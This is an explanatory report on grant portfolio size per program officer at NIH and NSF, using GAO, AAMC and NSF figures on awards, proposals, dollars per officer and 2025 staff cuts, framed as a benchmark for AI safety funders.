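# Grant portfolio size per program officer at NIH, NSF and large foundations, and what it implies for AI safety funders

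## What a program officer does and how workload is counted

A program officer works for a funder, assessing proposals, recommending or overseeing grants, and dealing with the people who receive them. Large private foundations and government research agencies both employ program officers. In the United States, these agencies include the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most other sciences and in engineering. NIH often calls its program officers "program officials". Funders of AI safety, meaning work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, tend to use the term "grantmaker", and a grantmaker usually investigates and recommends grants directly.

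The number of proposals, grants and dollars one officer can handle roughly limits what a funder can do with its staff. This limit matters to young funders with growing budgets. They can look to older agencies and foundations for a benchmark, but the numbers are hard to compare. Some funders count only their scientific staff, while others count everyone who works on a grant. An officer who works from other people's reviews also has a different job from one who must investigate each applicant alone.

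### The life of a grant

NIH consists of 27 institutes and centers, most with their own grant budgets. An ordinary research grant starts with a program official in one institute. According to NIH, program officials develop research initiatives, write the notices that invite applications, and advise scientists before and after an award. They may not edit an application, give specific advice on experimental design, or steer the application to a particular review panel.

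Once the application arrives, referral staff check that it complies with the rules and assign it to an institute and a panel. A scientific review officer, whose job is separate from the program official's, recruits the outside reviewers (experts who are not on the funder's staff), screens them for conflicts of interest and writes up the panel's discussion. For each application the panel discusses, the overall impact score is the average of the voting reviewers' scores (Cobb 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*).

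The institute's advisory council reviews the application next. NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* calls this a "dual review system" in which the panel judges scientific merit and the council judges relevance to the institute's mission. In practice, the council's review can be brief. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), according to NIAID's *Second-Level Review*, the council mainly checks for obstacles, such as unresolved concerns about human subjects or animals, and for special cases, such as foreign applications. It does not repeat the scientific review.

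If the institute decides to fund an application, its grants management staff handle the budget, compliance and paperwork. A grants management officer negotiates the award and, under NIH policy, is the only official who can commit federal money to it or change its terms. A grants management specialist does the day-to-day work. The program official oversees the science.

The program officer and grants management staff then review the grant every year. *Monitoring of External Research Can Be Improved* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. The recipient files progress and financial reports. The program officer checks whether progress is satisfactory, whether there is a plan for any delays, and whether the goals have changed. Grants management staff check the budget and look for overlap with the recipient's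 other grants. The next year's funding depends on the outcome. When a recipient expects to have more than a quarter of the year's budget left over, grants management staff also have to find out why. GAO found that this applied to at least 12,000 awards in fiscal year 2023, nearly a fifth of active awards.

When a project ends, the recipient owes final reports. NIH sends reminders, and if the reports are still missing a year after the end date, its policy is to close the award without them. In August 2024 GAO found 656 awards that had passed that point and were still open. That is a tiny share of all the awards NIH had made over the decade, but chasing late reports takes staff time that a count of active grants leaves out.

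### Who chooses

The program official in this story neither picked the reviewers nor made the decision. Under NIH's *2.4.4 Disposition of Applications*, the institute's director or a delegate makes the final decision, choosing among the applications that both the review panel and the advisory council have favored. The council can therefore block an award but cannot make one. Mervis (2025), in *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*, gives a slightly different account, in which the councils have the final say.

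Around half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff for the panel's score within which they would normally fund an application. NIH (2025) ended its reliance on paylines from the January 2026 council round, and directors now weigh the whole peer review against their institute's priorities and budget.

NSF program officers do much more of the work and have much more discretion. According to NSF, the program officer checks each proposal for completeness, picks the outside reviewers, reads their reviews and recommends an award or a rejection. The reviewers only advise, so an officer may pass over a proposal with uniformly excellent scores, or favor a riskier one because it opens a new field or balances the program's other grants. If the division director concurs, a grants officer, who alone can commit NSF's money, issues the award. A former NSF staff member told Mervis that concurring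 on grant recommendations is a division director's main job.

NSF has been changing this process quickly. In December 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown and heavy staff losses, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews per full proposal from three to two and encouraged officers to skip the panel discussion when the written reviews were enough for a decision. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) confirmed that NSF staff can supply one of the two reviews. Proposal counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable as measures of workload, because each proposal now represents less work. The December memo also required the Chief Science Officer to sign off on awards after the division director. The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Updates* reports that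 one NSF directorate planned to replace its three divisions with five sections, which could eliminate the title of division director there.

Another layer of approval may be added. A draft of NSF's rules would have required senior leaders to review funding recommendations (Cobb, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, July 2026). NSF has since dropped its plan to follow the White House budget office's proposal, at least for now (van Deelen, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, November 2026). The proposed government-wide rule, which would give political appointees more power over grants, is still pending. The White House cannot make it final before mid-December 2026 (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026).

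Many private foundations have no standing review panel. Practice varies a lot, but commonly a program officer finds or invites a proposal, talks to the applicant, checks the budget and track record, perhaps asks a few experts, and writes the case for a grant. A senior executive or the board then approves it. NSF does something similar on a small scale. Its staff alone review proposals for EAGER grants, which pay up to $400,000 over at most two years for early, exploratory work.

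A foundation officer's job can also go beyond passive grantmaking, which is assessing the proposals that arrive. In active grantmaking, officers look for gaps, recruit founders and help create new grantees. They may spend weeks on an organization that does not yet exist and so has submitted no proposal to count.

Nobody has shown which arrangement picks better research. Faherty (2026), who interviewed scientists and others about both agencies, concluded in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that there is plenty of theory but little hard evidence on questions such as whether reviewers or program officers should have more power. The effect on workload is clearer. NIH officers work mostly on grants already running, because other staff organize the review, while NSF officers also handle incoming proposals.

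### Four measures of workload

Proposals per officer is the number of applications, funded or declined, that one officer handles in a year. New awards per year is the number of grants an officer brings to approval in a year. The active portfolio is the number of grants an officer is overseeing at a given time. Dollars per officer, or dollars per grantmaker, is the funder's yearly grant money divided by its grantmaking staff. All four count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people count as one.

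A hypothetical funder can illustrate how the measures fit together. It receives 1,000 applications a year and approves 200, each worth $300,000 a year for four years. It has 20 full-time program officers and 10 full-time support staff, and has run at this level for many years.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per officer | 1,000 applications ÷ 20 officers | 50 a year |
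| New awards per year | 200 awards ÷ 20 officers | 10 a year |
| Active portfolio | 800 running grants ÷ 20 officers | 40 grants |
| Dollars per officer | $240 million ÷ 20 officers | $12 million a year |
| Dollars per staff member, with support staff | $240 million ÷ 30 people | $8 million a year |

The $240 million is 800 active grants at $300,000 each. The funder can truthfully report either $12 million or $8 million per person, so a per-person figure means little without knowing which staff were counted. GAO, for instance, counts program officers and grants management staff together when it reports on NIH's oversight workforce.

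Grant size also distorts the dollar figure. If the same funder made 100 awards a year at $600,000 instead of 200 at $300,000, each officer would take on five new grants a year and oversee 20. Both counts would be half what they were, but the dollar figure would still be $12 million.

The 800 running grants come from a simple rule. In a steady state,

active portfolio = new awards per year × average grant length in years.

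An officer who takes on 10 new four-year grants every year will have 40 active at once, a relation known in queueing theory as Little's law. It holds once the funder has made about the same number of awards every year for at least as long as a grant lasts. It also works in reverse, which helps when a funder publishes only one of the numbers. An officer with 100 active five-year grants must be taking on about 20 new ones a year. The typical NIH research project grant lasts four to five years, according to GAO, so each additional award an officer takes on every year adds four or five active grants to the portfolio.

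Grant length therefore matters as much as the number of awards. In September 2026, NSF's acting head promised more opportunities to request awards of five years or longer (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). If the invented funder moved to five-year grants and still made 200 a year, each officer's portfolio would grow from 40 to 50 and yearly spending would rise from $240 million to $300 million. If its budget could not grow, it would have to cut new awards to 160 a year. Each officer would still oversee 40 grants and read 50 applications, but would fund eight of them instead of 10.

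Extensions can increase the number of grants per officer without adding money. NIH institutes sometimes delay the next year's money so that a recipient can spend what is left over, and the grant then runs longer. If every grant at the invented funder took five years to spend its four years of money, the portfolio would rise to 50 grants per officer and the dollars would stay the same.

### Commitment and payout

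A commitment is the total a funder promises when it approves a grant, and payout is what it pays in a given year. The invented funder commits $1.2 million to each grant. In the steady state, its annual commitments equal its annual payout. Its 200 new grants a year come to $240 million, and its payments on 800 running grants also total $240 million a year.

These measures diverge when the funder grows. If it doubles to 400 new awards a year and hires nobody, commitments jump at once to $480 million. Payout that year is only $300 million, because 600 of the 1,000 running grants date from the smaller years, and it takes three more years to reach $480 million. In the first year, dollars per officer are $24 million by commitment and $15 million by payout. New awards per officer double immediately to 20, while the active portfolio climbs from 40 to 80 over four years, by 10 grants a year. A fast-growing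 funder can therefore look comfortably staffed by its active portfolio for a few years, because reports and renewals from its newest grants are not yet due.

If a funder makes 20 percent more four-year awards every year, its annual commitments stay about 29 percent above its payout. The gap is widest for a new funder, which pays out only a quarter of what it has committed in its first year. A shrinking funder pays out more than it commits.

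The NIH dollars in GAO's audit are the sums NIH obligated, or legally committed, for each award's current budget period, usually 12 months, so they behave much like payout. NSF prefers standard grants, which set aside the whole sum at the start, to continuing grants, which release it in yearly installments. The December 2025 memo tells officers to use standard grants where they can, to reduce commitments in later years. A four-year standard grant counts entirely toward one year's total, although the officer will oversee it for four years.

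Switching from one method to the other can distort the figures for years. If the invented funder switched to paying grants in full at the start, on a fixed budget of $240 million, it would still owe $180 million on older grants in the first year. The remaining $60 million would fund 50 new grants instead of 200. The number of new grants would rise to 100 in the second year, 150 in the third and 200 in the fourth. In the first year, each officer would still read 50 proposals but could recommend only two or three.

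## Active awards per program officer at NIH

In fiscal year 2023, NIH had 64,946 active awards and an estimated 1,686 full-time program officials, or 38.5 awards and $21 million of that year's grant money per official. These figures come from the tables in GAO's audit, which cover 2014 to 2023 and exclude research contracts, which account for about 2 percent of the money.

NIH's yearly award count can stand in for the active portfolio because, before 2025, NIH paid for most grants one year at a time (Congressional Research Service, *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, 2026). A running grant therefore appears once in each year's count, whether it is new or in its fourth year. The count misses grants that are past their planned end date and spending leftover money, so the true portfolio is probably somewhat larger.

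An official with 38.5 awards who did nothing else in an 1,800-hour working year could spend about 47 hours on each. The real figure must be lower, because officials also advise applicants and develop new programs. *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (Ginexi, 2026), given to a House task force, describes 22 years as an NIH program official, ending in April 2025. Ginexi helped write 18 funding programs that led to more than 1,000 awards, and a count of awards per officer does not include this work.

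Ginexi also managed a portfolio of "more than $132 million", which is hard to compare with GAO's average. If that is the full value of four- or five-year grants all running at once, it equals $26 million to $33 million a year, well above the average. If it is the total over 22 years, it equals $6 million a year.

### Growth from 2014 to 2023

| Fiscal year | Awards | Program officials (estimated) | Awards per official | Grant money per official, in 2023 dollars |
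|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50,296 | 1,407 | 35.7 | $19.7 million |
| 2017 | 53,524 | 1,488 | 36.0 | $19.9 million |
| 2020 | 61,426 | 1,616 | 38.0 | $22.7 million |
| 2023 | 64,946 | 1,686 | 38.5 | $21.2 million |

Over the decade, the number of awards grew by 29 percent and the number of program officials by 20 percent, so the average official had about three more awards, an increase of 8 percent. That is a small change given how much NIH's research budget grew, and it suggests that NIH hired officials roughly in step with its awards.

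Without the adjustment for inflation, money per official rose much faster, from $15.5 million to $21.2 million. Nearly all of the difference is the rising cost of research. The average award was worth about $550,000 a year in 2023 dollars at both the start and end of the period, so the real increase came from officials having more awards, not larger ones.

### From active awards to new awards

If an official's portfolio stays at 38.5 active awards and each award lasts four to five years, the official takes on about 8 to 10 new awards a year.

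Direct counts of new awards give a slightly higher figure. Grant Witness's *NIH Funding Curves* (2026), from a project that tracks disruptions to federal grants, reports an average of 19,769 new and competitively renewed awards a year in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, or 11.7 per official at 2023 staffing. Grant Witness counts more kinds of award than GAO does, which inflates the figure slightly. In its data, 29 percent of awards were new or competitively renewed, and the rest were routine yearly renewals. Applying that share to GAO's 38.5 awards per official gives 11 a year.

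The likely reason is that many NIH awards are shorter than the typical research project grant. A 29 percent share implies an average length of about three and a half years. Exploratory grants (R21s) and small grants (R03s) run for two years at most, and many fellowships last two or three. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted about 2,200 R21 and R03 awards between October 2022 and April 2023, against about 13,600 R01s, the standard research grant. A fair range for the average official is therefore 8 to 12 awards a year. Some of these are competitive renewals, where the official already knows the scientist and the project, so the number of unfamiliar projects is smaller.

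The workload varies over the year. Officials at the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities told GAO that they are sometimes short of staff near the end of the fiscal year. According to AAMC's monthly figures, NIH issued 37 percent of its fiscal 2023 awards in the last three months of the year. In fiscal 2025, after months of delay, it issued half of its awards in those three months.

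### How firm the count is

The number of awards is well established, but the number of program officials is much less certain. AAMC's total for fiscal 2023 is 65,388 awards, within 1 percent of GAO's. NIH told GAO that it was not certain how many program officials it has, because staff with different job titles do the work. Many are "health science administrators", but some staff with that title oversee no grants. NIH was working on making the titles more consistent.

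GAO also found that NIH's first figures for program officers did not match NIH's public grants database, and NIH then revised them. GAO judged the revised figures reliable enough "for describing trends in oversight staffing", but that does not establish that the number of officers in any given year is right. If NIH miscounted in the same way every year, the trend would still be correct. The 2023 load would be 48 awards per officer if there were 20 percent fewer officers than NIH estimated, and 32 if there were 20 percent more.

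GAO's NIH-wide total for 2023 is 2,183 program officers and grants management staff, 123 more than the 2,060 in its table of institutes. The additional 123 positions presumably belong to the Office of the Director, which GAO left out of the table because that office does not directly manage awards. The difference was 45 in 2014.

These positions make the average load look lighter than it is for people with portfolios. At the institutes alone, combined staff grew by 16 percent while awards grew by 29 percent, so awards per person rose from 28 to 31. If all 123 positions were program officials, the program officials left at the institutes would have had about 41 active awards each in 2023, rather than 38.5.

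### The spread between institutes

For each institute, GAO counts program officers and grants management staff together, so the ratios below are awards per person across both jobs. The NIH-wide ratio for 2023 is about 30.

| Institute or center | Awards, 2023 | Combined staff, 2023 | Awards per person, 2014 | Awards per person, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Sciences | 7,895 | 119 | 63 | 66 |
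| Eye | 1,744 | 33 | 56 | 53 |
| Deafness and Other Communication Disorders | 1,183 | 24 | 56 | 49 |
| Arthritis and Musculoskeletal and Skin Diseases | 1,565 | 38 | 46 | 41 |
| Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases | 4,488 | 114 | 38 | 39 |
| Aging | 4,928 | 127 | 32 | 39 |
| Fogarty International Center | 437 | 12 | 27 | 36 |
| Neurological Disorders and Stroke | 4,877 | 137 | 48 | 36 |
| Dental and Craniofacial Research | 985 | 30 | 23 | 33 |
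| Mental Health | 3,622 | 114 | 32 | 32 |
| Library of Medicine | 220 | 7 | 17 | 31 |
| Heart, Lung, and Blood | 6,167 | 198 | 25 | 31 |
| Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering | 940 | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Child Health and Human Development | 3,059 | 105 | 24 | 29 |
| Environmental Health Sciences | 1,085 | 42 | 26 | 26 |
| Cancer | 8,531 | 346 | 21 | 25 |
| Allergy and Infectious Diseases | 6,424 | 265 | 19 | 24 |
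| Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism | 1,186 | 52 | 21 | 23 |
| Drug Abuse | 2,316 | 102 | 25 | 23 |
| Minority Health and Health Disparities | 786 | 35 | 15 | 22 |
| Complementary and Integrative Health | 332 | 18 | 25 | 18 |
| Human Genome Research | 692 | 38 | 12 | 18 |
| Nursing Research | 358 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Translational Sciences | 418 | 53 | 9 | 8 |

Staff at General Medical Sciences have eight times as many awards per person as staff at Translational Sciences. If both had the NIH-wide mix of the two jobs, a program officer would have about 86 awards at General Medical Sciences and 10 at Translational Sciences, though their real mixes may differ. Institute size does not explain the differences, since the Eye Institute, with 33 staff, has more than twice as many awards per person as the Cancer Institute, with 346.

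The kind of award probably explains a good part of the difference. General Medical Sciences mostly funds basic research, much of it through grants to single laboratories, which program officers oversee largely by reading a yearly report. The biggest program at Translational Sciences supports large clinical research hubs at academic medical centers, each of which counts as a single award but can involve many investigators and services.

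Cooperative agreements and clinical trials also take more work per award. NIH staff take a substantial part in projects under cooperative agreements, for instance by sitting on the steering committee. Trials have patient safety and recruitment problems that laboratory studies do not. The rules on unspent money add to the work. Recipients of most grants can carry it into the next year automatically, but GAO notes that trials, cooperative agreements and awards to individuals lack this right.

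The Cancer Institute's low count is harder to explain. Its grants totaled between $4.0 billion and $4.6 billion a year in fiscal 2021 to 2023, or roughly $470,000 to $540,000 per award. That is no more than the NIH average, so unusually large awards cannot explain the low count. The institute also handles less money per person, at $12 million to $13 million compared with about $16 million across NIH.

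Some of the gap may come from how closely the Cancer Institute manages its grants. Of the four institutes whose officials GAO interviewed, only the Cancer Institute tracked unspent balances across all its research project grants. It deducted an average of $81 million a year from later payments, across more than 4,000 grants. Nobody has measured how much staff time this takes. The uncertain titles could also explain some of the gap, if the Cancer Institute's figure includes more people who do other jobs.

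Management choices have changed the ratios too. The Institute on Aging more than doubled its awards between 2014 and 2023 and nearly doubled its staff, a staffing increase its officials called intentional. Neurological Disorders and Stroke increased its staff by 69 percent while its awards grew by 26 percent, and its load fell from 48 to 36 awards per program officer. The Cancer Institute took on 19 percent more awards with 1.5 percent more staff. Its officials told GAO they knew of no intentional change in staffing.

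The number of active awards per program officer rose at 16 of the 24 institutes and centers. Officials at the National Cancer Institute, the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, and NIH's central grants policy office told GAO that workload made it challenging to oversee grants after they were awarded. Those from the Cancer Institute and the policy office said the work had grown with the number of awards, though perhaps not in proportion.

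### Late final reports

If heavy portfolios harmed oversight, one sign might be overdue final reports that nobody chased. GAO counted a final report as late if it had not arrived within 120 days of the project's end. In August 2024, 959 awards had late final progress reports, about 0.2 percent of those that should have filed since January 2014. In September 2024, 1,283 awards had late financial reports.

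The National Institute on Aging and the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke accounted for nearly half of the late progress reports. Each had a rate of about 0.8 percent, compared with roughly 0.13 percent for the other 22 institutes and centers combined. In 2023 the two institutes had 39 and 36 awards per program officer, respectively, a little above the table's median of 31.

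Load was probably not the main cause, because General Medical Sciences had the heaviest load and almost certainly did not have the worst record. It makes about 12 percent of NIH's awards, so a rate of 0.8 percent would mean more than 400 late reports, most of those outside the two institutes GAO named. GAO would very likely have named an institute with as many late reports as those two combined.

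The late reports also have no simple relationship to growth in awards. Awards grew fastest at Aging, but they grew almost as fast at Minority Health, where staffing lagged much further behind, and GAO did not single out that institute. Awards at Neurological Disorders and Stroke grew by less than the average. Both that institute and Aging, which had high rates of late reports, had hired unusually quickly, so new staff or a changed procedure might be involved, though two cases cannot establish that. Workload in earlier years may also matter, since some of the late reports were due as early as 2015, when staff at Neurological Disorders and Stroke had heavier portfolios than they do now.

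A proper test would need the rate for every institute, but GAO published only two of the rates it calculated. It also did not check whether some recipients had received extensions, so a few of the "late" reports may not have been late. NIH had not worked out the causes, and GAO recommended that it do so. By December 2024, after GAO asked for the data, NIH had closed more than 200 of the awards on the original list, which suggests that at least some of them had lacked central attention.

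Late reports are also a weak measure of what an overloaded program officer would neglect. NIH's electronic system sends the reminders and a central office helps close the awards, so a report can arrive on time even if the officer has not thought about the science for a year. GAO's audit did not measure the quality of scientific oversight, such as how often an officer spotted a failing project early. The evidence therefore gives no sign that paperwork is worse at 66 awards per person than at 25, but it cannot settle whether the heavier load leads to worse science.

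### After the staff cuts of 2025

NIH has lost about a fifth of its workforce since January 2025, according to federal personnel data reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). KFF Health News puts the loss at about 4,400 people. NIH laid off 807 of them, including 340 in contracting and program management and 71 in general health science. Most of the others retired, resigned or left in other ways. New hires at the science agencies came to no more than 2 percent of staff in 2025, and the federal hiring freeze had no end date as of February 2026, when Zhang wrote.

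None of these figures separates out program officers. In March 2025, GAO asked NIH how the administration's actions had affected oversight staffing, and NIH said it could not answer in time because of competing demands. Ginexi, citing an analysis in *Science*, testified that 1,112 workers with PhDs had left NIH. Program officers often have doctorates, but so do the scientists in NIH's own laboratories, and nobody has published how many of those who left were in each group. *Early FY26 NIH Funding Not Getting Out The Door* (2026), from 27 UNIHTED, an advocacy group for NIH workers, reports "extreme shortages" of grants management staff at many institutes but gives no headcount.

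NIH made 58,471 awards worth $35.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to AAMC, so a rough estimate is still possible for that year. The table shows the number of awards per program official under different assumptions about how many officials had left, starting from the 2023 estimate.

| Assumed loss of program officials | Officials remaining | Awards per official, 2025 | Dollars per official, 2025 |
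|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,686 | 35 | $21 million |
| 10 percent | 1,517 | 39 | $23 million |
| 20 percent | 1,349 | 43 | $26 million |
| 30 percent | 1,180 | 50 | $30 million |

If program officials left at the same rate as everyone else at NIH, each remaining official had about 43 awards, compared with 38.5 in 2023. The load would have been 48 if the number of awards had not also fallen. Both figures for 2025 assume that NIH had as many officials at the start of that year as in 2023. They use staffing from the end of 2025, so the average load during the year was probably a little lower.

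The dollar figures overstate the change in yearly spending. In 2025 NIH began paying for more grants in full upfront, so part of the $35.3 billion is for later years.

Other parts of the job also grew. The Congressional Research Service reports that applications for research grants rose by 13 percent in fiscal 2025, while the success rate for research project grants fell from 19 to 13 percent. If NIH lost a fifth of its program officials, each remaining official had about 40 percent more applications. New and competitively renewed awards fell to 16,938, by Grant Witness's count, but on that assumption there were still nearly 13 per official, one more than before.

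Terminations gave NIH officials work they had almost never done before. NIH ended fewer than six grants midstream between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited by the Congressional Research Service. By April 10, 2026, the government had terminated 1,392. Ginexi's broader count, which includes suspensions, is at least 5,468. NIH later reinstated many of the grants, so staff may have had to stop and restart the same award, and neither step appears as a change in portfolio size.

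Dividing the year's awards by the number of officials undercounts portfolios in fiscal 2026, because grants that NIH paid in full in 2025 still need oversight but no longer appear in the count. By July 31, 2026, NIH had made about 10,000 fewer awards than at the same point in fiscal 2024, according to AAMC (2026). If that gap lasted until the end of September, the year's total would be about 54,000. The 1,349 officials would then average about 40 awards each, plus an unknown number of prepaid grants.

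The drop comes partly from the accounting and partly from NIH starting fewer grants. AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026) reports 6,224 new and competitively renewed awards by June 30, down from 7,959 at that point two years earlier. Portfolios will shrink over the next few years if NIH keeps starting fewer grants. Congress has limited the money NIH may put into prepaid grants in fiscal 2026 to the 2025 level, which slows the accounting distortion but does not undo it. Calculating a reliable current ratio would require the number of program officials and the number of grants still running, including prepaid ones, and NIH has not published current figures for either.

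## Proposals per program officer at NSF

NSF's program officers handle incoming proposals as well as active grants, so a count of active awards would leave out most of their work. NSF's *Report to the National Science Board* (2017), an annual account of its review process, shows that the agency acted on 49,285 full proposals in fiscal year 2016 and funded 11,877 of them, or 24 percent. Its officers therefore handled about three declined proposals for every one funded.

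Program officers do nearly as much work before rejecting a proposal as before funding one, though only an award requires years of oversight afterward. The choice can also be close. In 2016, NSF declined $3.9 billion in proposals that reviewers had rated "Very Good" or better, including $1.6 billion in proposals rated at least as highly as the average funded one.

Proposals can also increase without a matching increase in awards. NSF acted on over 52 percent more proposals in 2012 than in 2001 (NSF, 2013). The table shows full proposals, awards and preliminary proposals, which are short versions that some programs require before a full proposal.

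| Fiscal year | Full proposals | Preliminary proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 42,352 | 1,874 | 10,425 | 25% |
| 2009 | 45,181 | 3,856 | 14,595 | 32% |
| 2010 | 55,542 | 2,883 | 12,996 | 23% |
| 2011 | 51,562 | 965 | 11,192 | 22% |
| 2012 | 48,613 | 5,135 | 11,524 | 24% |
| 2014 | 48,051 | 4,911 | 10,958 | 23% |
| 2016 | 49,285 | 4,584 | 11,877 | 24% |

In 2009, Congress gave NSF an extra $3 billion as part of an economic stimulus, and the success rate jumped to 32 percent. The next year, NSF acted on 23 percent more proposals and made 11 percent fewer awards, probably because the extra money had attracted applicants who then competed for an ordinary budget. Measured by new awards, program officers' load fell that year, even though they had about 10,000 more proposals to handle.

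### The officers and their load

NSF had 506 program officers at the end of fiscal 2016, 10 more than a year earlier. Of these, 265 (52 percent) were permanent employees, 178 (35 percent) were on loan from other institutions, and 63 held other temporary appointments. Of those on loan, 139 came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets NSF pay for them through a grant to their home institution, usually a university. The other 39 were visiting scientists, on loan for up to three years.

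If loaned officers stay about three years, NSF has to replace around 60 officers a year, or 12 percent of the total, to keep its numbers steady. New officers must take two training sessions on merit review within 90 days, and NSF encourages them to take more during their first year. NSF lists mentoring new staff among its officers' growing tasks, along with outreach and coordination between programs.

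The 49,285 full proposals work out to 97 for each of the 506 officers, or 106 with preliminary proposals included. An officer who spent an entire 1,800-hour year on proposals could give each one about 17 hours.

The load on officers who processed proposals was higher, because some of the 506 processed none. NSF does not say how many. If a tenth processed none, the others averaged 108 full proposals each, and if a fifth did, 122. The load also depends on the field. Engineering funded 20 percent of its proposals and Geosciences 31 percent, so engineering officers handled about five proposals for each award and geosciences officers just over three.

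NSF describes the number of proposals per program officer as relatively stable from 2011 to 2016 once preliminary proposals are included. The combined number of proposals stayed between 52,500 and 53,900 in those years, so the number of officers cannot have changed much either. In 2016, NSF told 77 percent of applicants the outcome within six months, against a goal of 75 percent. Speed is weak evidence of how carefully officers chose, but it does suggest that about 100 proposals a year was a workable load for officers with outside reviewers.

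More recent figures are incomplete. *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (Rissi 2023) reports 11,344 awards and a 26 percent funding rate, which implies about 43,600 proposals, but it has no section on program officers. NSF's *FY 2019 Performance and Financial Highlights* gives 41,000 proposals. If NSF still had about 506 officers, each had an average of 81 proposals in 2019 and 86 in 2021, noticeably fewer than in 2016.

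### Awards and dollars per officer

The average NSF program officer handled 23 new awards in 2016, about twice as many as an NIH official. NSF also issued 5,023 yearly installments on continuing grants and 3,381 supplements that year, which adds about 17 actions per officer. These take much less work than a new award, but someone still has to read the progress report or the supplement request.

If the average award ran for three years, Little's law implies that an officer with 23 new awards a year would oversee about 70 at once, nearly double the NIH average. With two-year awards, the figure would be about 47. NSF's officers therefore appear to have more active grants than NIH's, in addition to the incoming proposals, though NSF's award count includes small items such as workshops and travel.

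NSF has less money per program officer than NIH. Congress appropriated $8.1 billion for NSF in fiscal 2019, or $16 million for each of the 506 officers it had in 2016. The true figure for 2016 is somewhat lower because NSF's budget was smaller that year. NIH had $21 million per official in 2023, and inflation accounts for some of the difference.

The $16 million per officer includes money that NSF does not award through ordinary grant competitions. In 2016, about 67 percent of NSF's funds, or about $11 million per officer, went to standard grants, continuing grants and supplements. Most of the rest went through other instruments, such as contracts and the cooperative agreements that pay for large facilities. The $11 million figure is the better one to compare with a funder that mostly makes project grants, because one large telescope can add millions to the average without giving any officer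 more proposals to handle.

NSF prefers standard grants, which it funds in full up front, so its yearly dollars per officer are closer to total commitments than NIH's were before 2025. New standard grants took 41 percent of NSF's funds in 2016, up from 25 percent in 2006.

### Cutting the number of proposals

In January 2012, two divisions of NSF's biology directorate, Environmental Biology and Integrative Organismal Systems, began a three-year pilot to reduce the load on staff, reviewers and applicants. The divisions had been taking full proposals twice a year. Under the pilot, they took five-page preliminary proposals once a year, and panels reviewed these in the spring. Officers then invited fewer than half of the applicants to send a full proposal by late summer for a second review in the fall. Applicants who were not invited had to wait for the next year's round.

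NSF hired a consultant to evaluate the pilot. The consultant finished its report in spring 2017, and the biology directorate was still analyzing it that August. NSF's yearly counts give a fair idea of how the volume of work changed.

The biology directorate acted on 7,439 full proposals in 2011 and an average of 5,262 a year from 2012 to 2016, a 29 percent drop. The number of awards hardly changed, so the success rate rose from 18 percent to 26 percent. NSF cautions that the new rate is inflated because it excludes applicants rejected at the preliminary stage.

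The officers, however, had more documents to handle. Across NSF, binding preliminary proposals, after which only invited applicants may submit a full proposal, rose from 572 in 2011 to an average of 4,362 a year. If the two divisions account for nearly all of the increase, about 3,800 extra preliminary proposals replaced about 2,200 full ones. In that case, the pilot saved officers work only if a preliminary proposal took less than about 57 percent of the effort of a full one. A five-page document with no individual written reviews probably takes a reviewer less than that, but this is less certain for an officer, who must still put each one before a panel, make a decision and explain it to the applicant.

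NSF got a clearer result by removing deadlines. Its Division of Earth Sciences suspected that recurring deadlines prompted people to submit proposals, so it let one program accept them at any time. Submissions fell sharply and stayed down. In 2015 the division removed deadlines from four more programs. Together, these programs had received 805 proposals in 2014. They received 367 in the first full year without deadlines and 359 in the next.

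The success rate rose as well. The rule change probably caused the drop, since proposals to NSF as a whole were steady over the same years, though the division had no control group. Without a deadline, people may hold back a proposal until it is ready, or never finish it. NSF cannot tell from the counts whether any of the missing proposals were good. By 2021, submissions were about 10 percent below their 2018 level, and the National Science Board attributed much of the decrease to directorates dropping their deadlines. In Rissi's digest, the board asks whether the smaller pool of applicants has also become less diverse.

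NSF's geography and spatial sciences program made a smaller change, moving from two deadlines a year to one but letting officers invite a few promising applicants to revise and resubmit about two months after a rejection. NSF found that this reduced the work of staff, reviewers and applicants, raised the success rate and cut the cost of panels. The program has kept the arrangement.

Another program, on perception and cognition, recruited a standing group of 86 reviewers, later more than 100, each of whom wrote at most three reviews per round. Proposals that did badly in these written reviews no longer went to a panel. Experienced panelists said the discussions improved because they had more time for each remaining proposal. An outside committee that examined the program in 2015 recommended keeping the system.

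### Staff losses and the two-review rule

On February 25, 2026, NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told the National Science Board that the agency had about 1,300 staff, 35 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations*. He called that number "too low". That means NSF had about 2,000 staff in February 2025.

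Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) gives a smaller loss of 18.3 percent between September 2024 and October 2025. This covers a different period, and some staff who took the government's resignation offer may have stayed on the payroll, on paid leave, until after October.

Neither figure counts program officers separately. The cuts may have hit them harder than other staff, since nearly half of them held non-permanent posts in 2016. Van Deelen reported in *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions* that an internal memo in May 2025 announced layoffs of senior executives and an end to roughly 300 temporary positions. NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a memo to staff from the same week, attributes the cuts to the administration's instruction to shrink the federal workforce and its spending. NSF planned to spend the savings on the administration's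 priorities.

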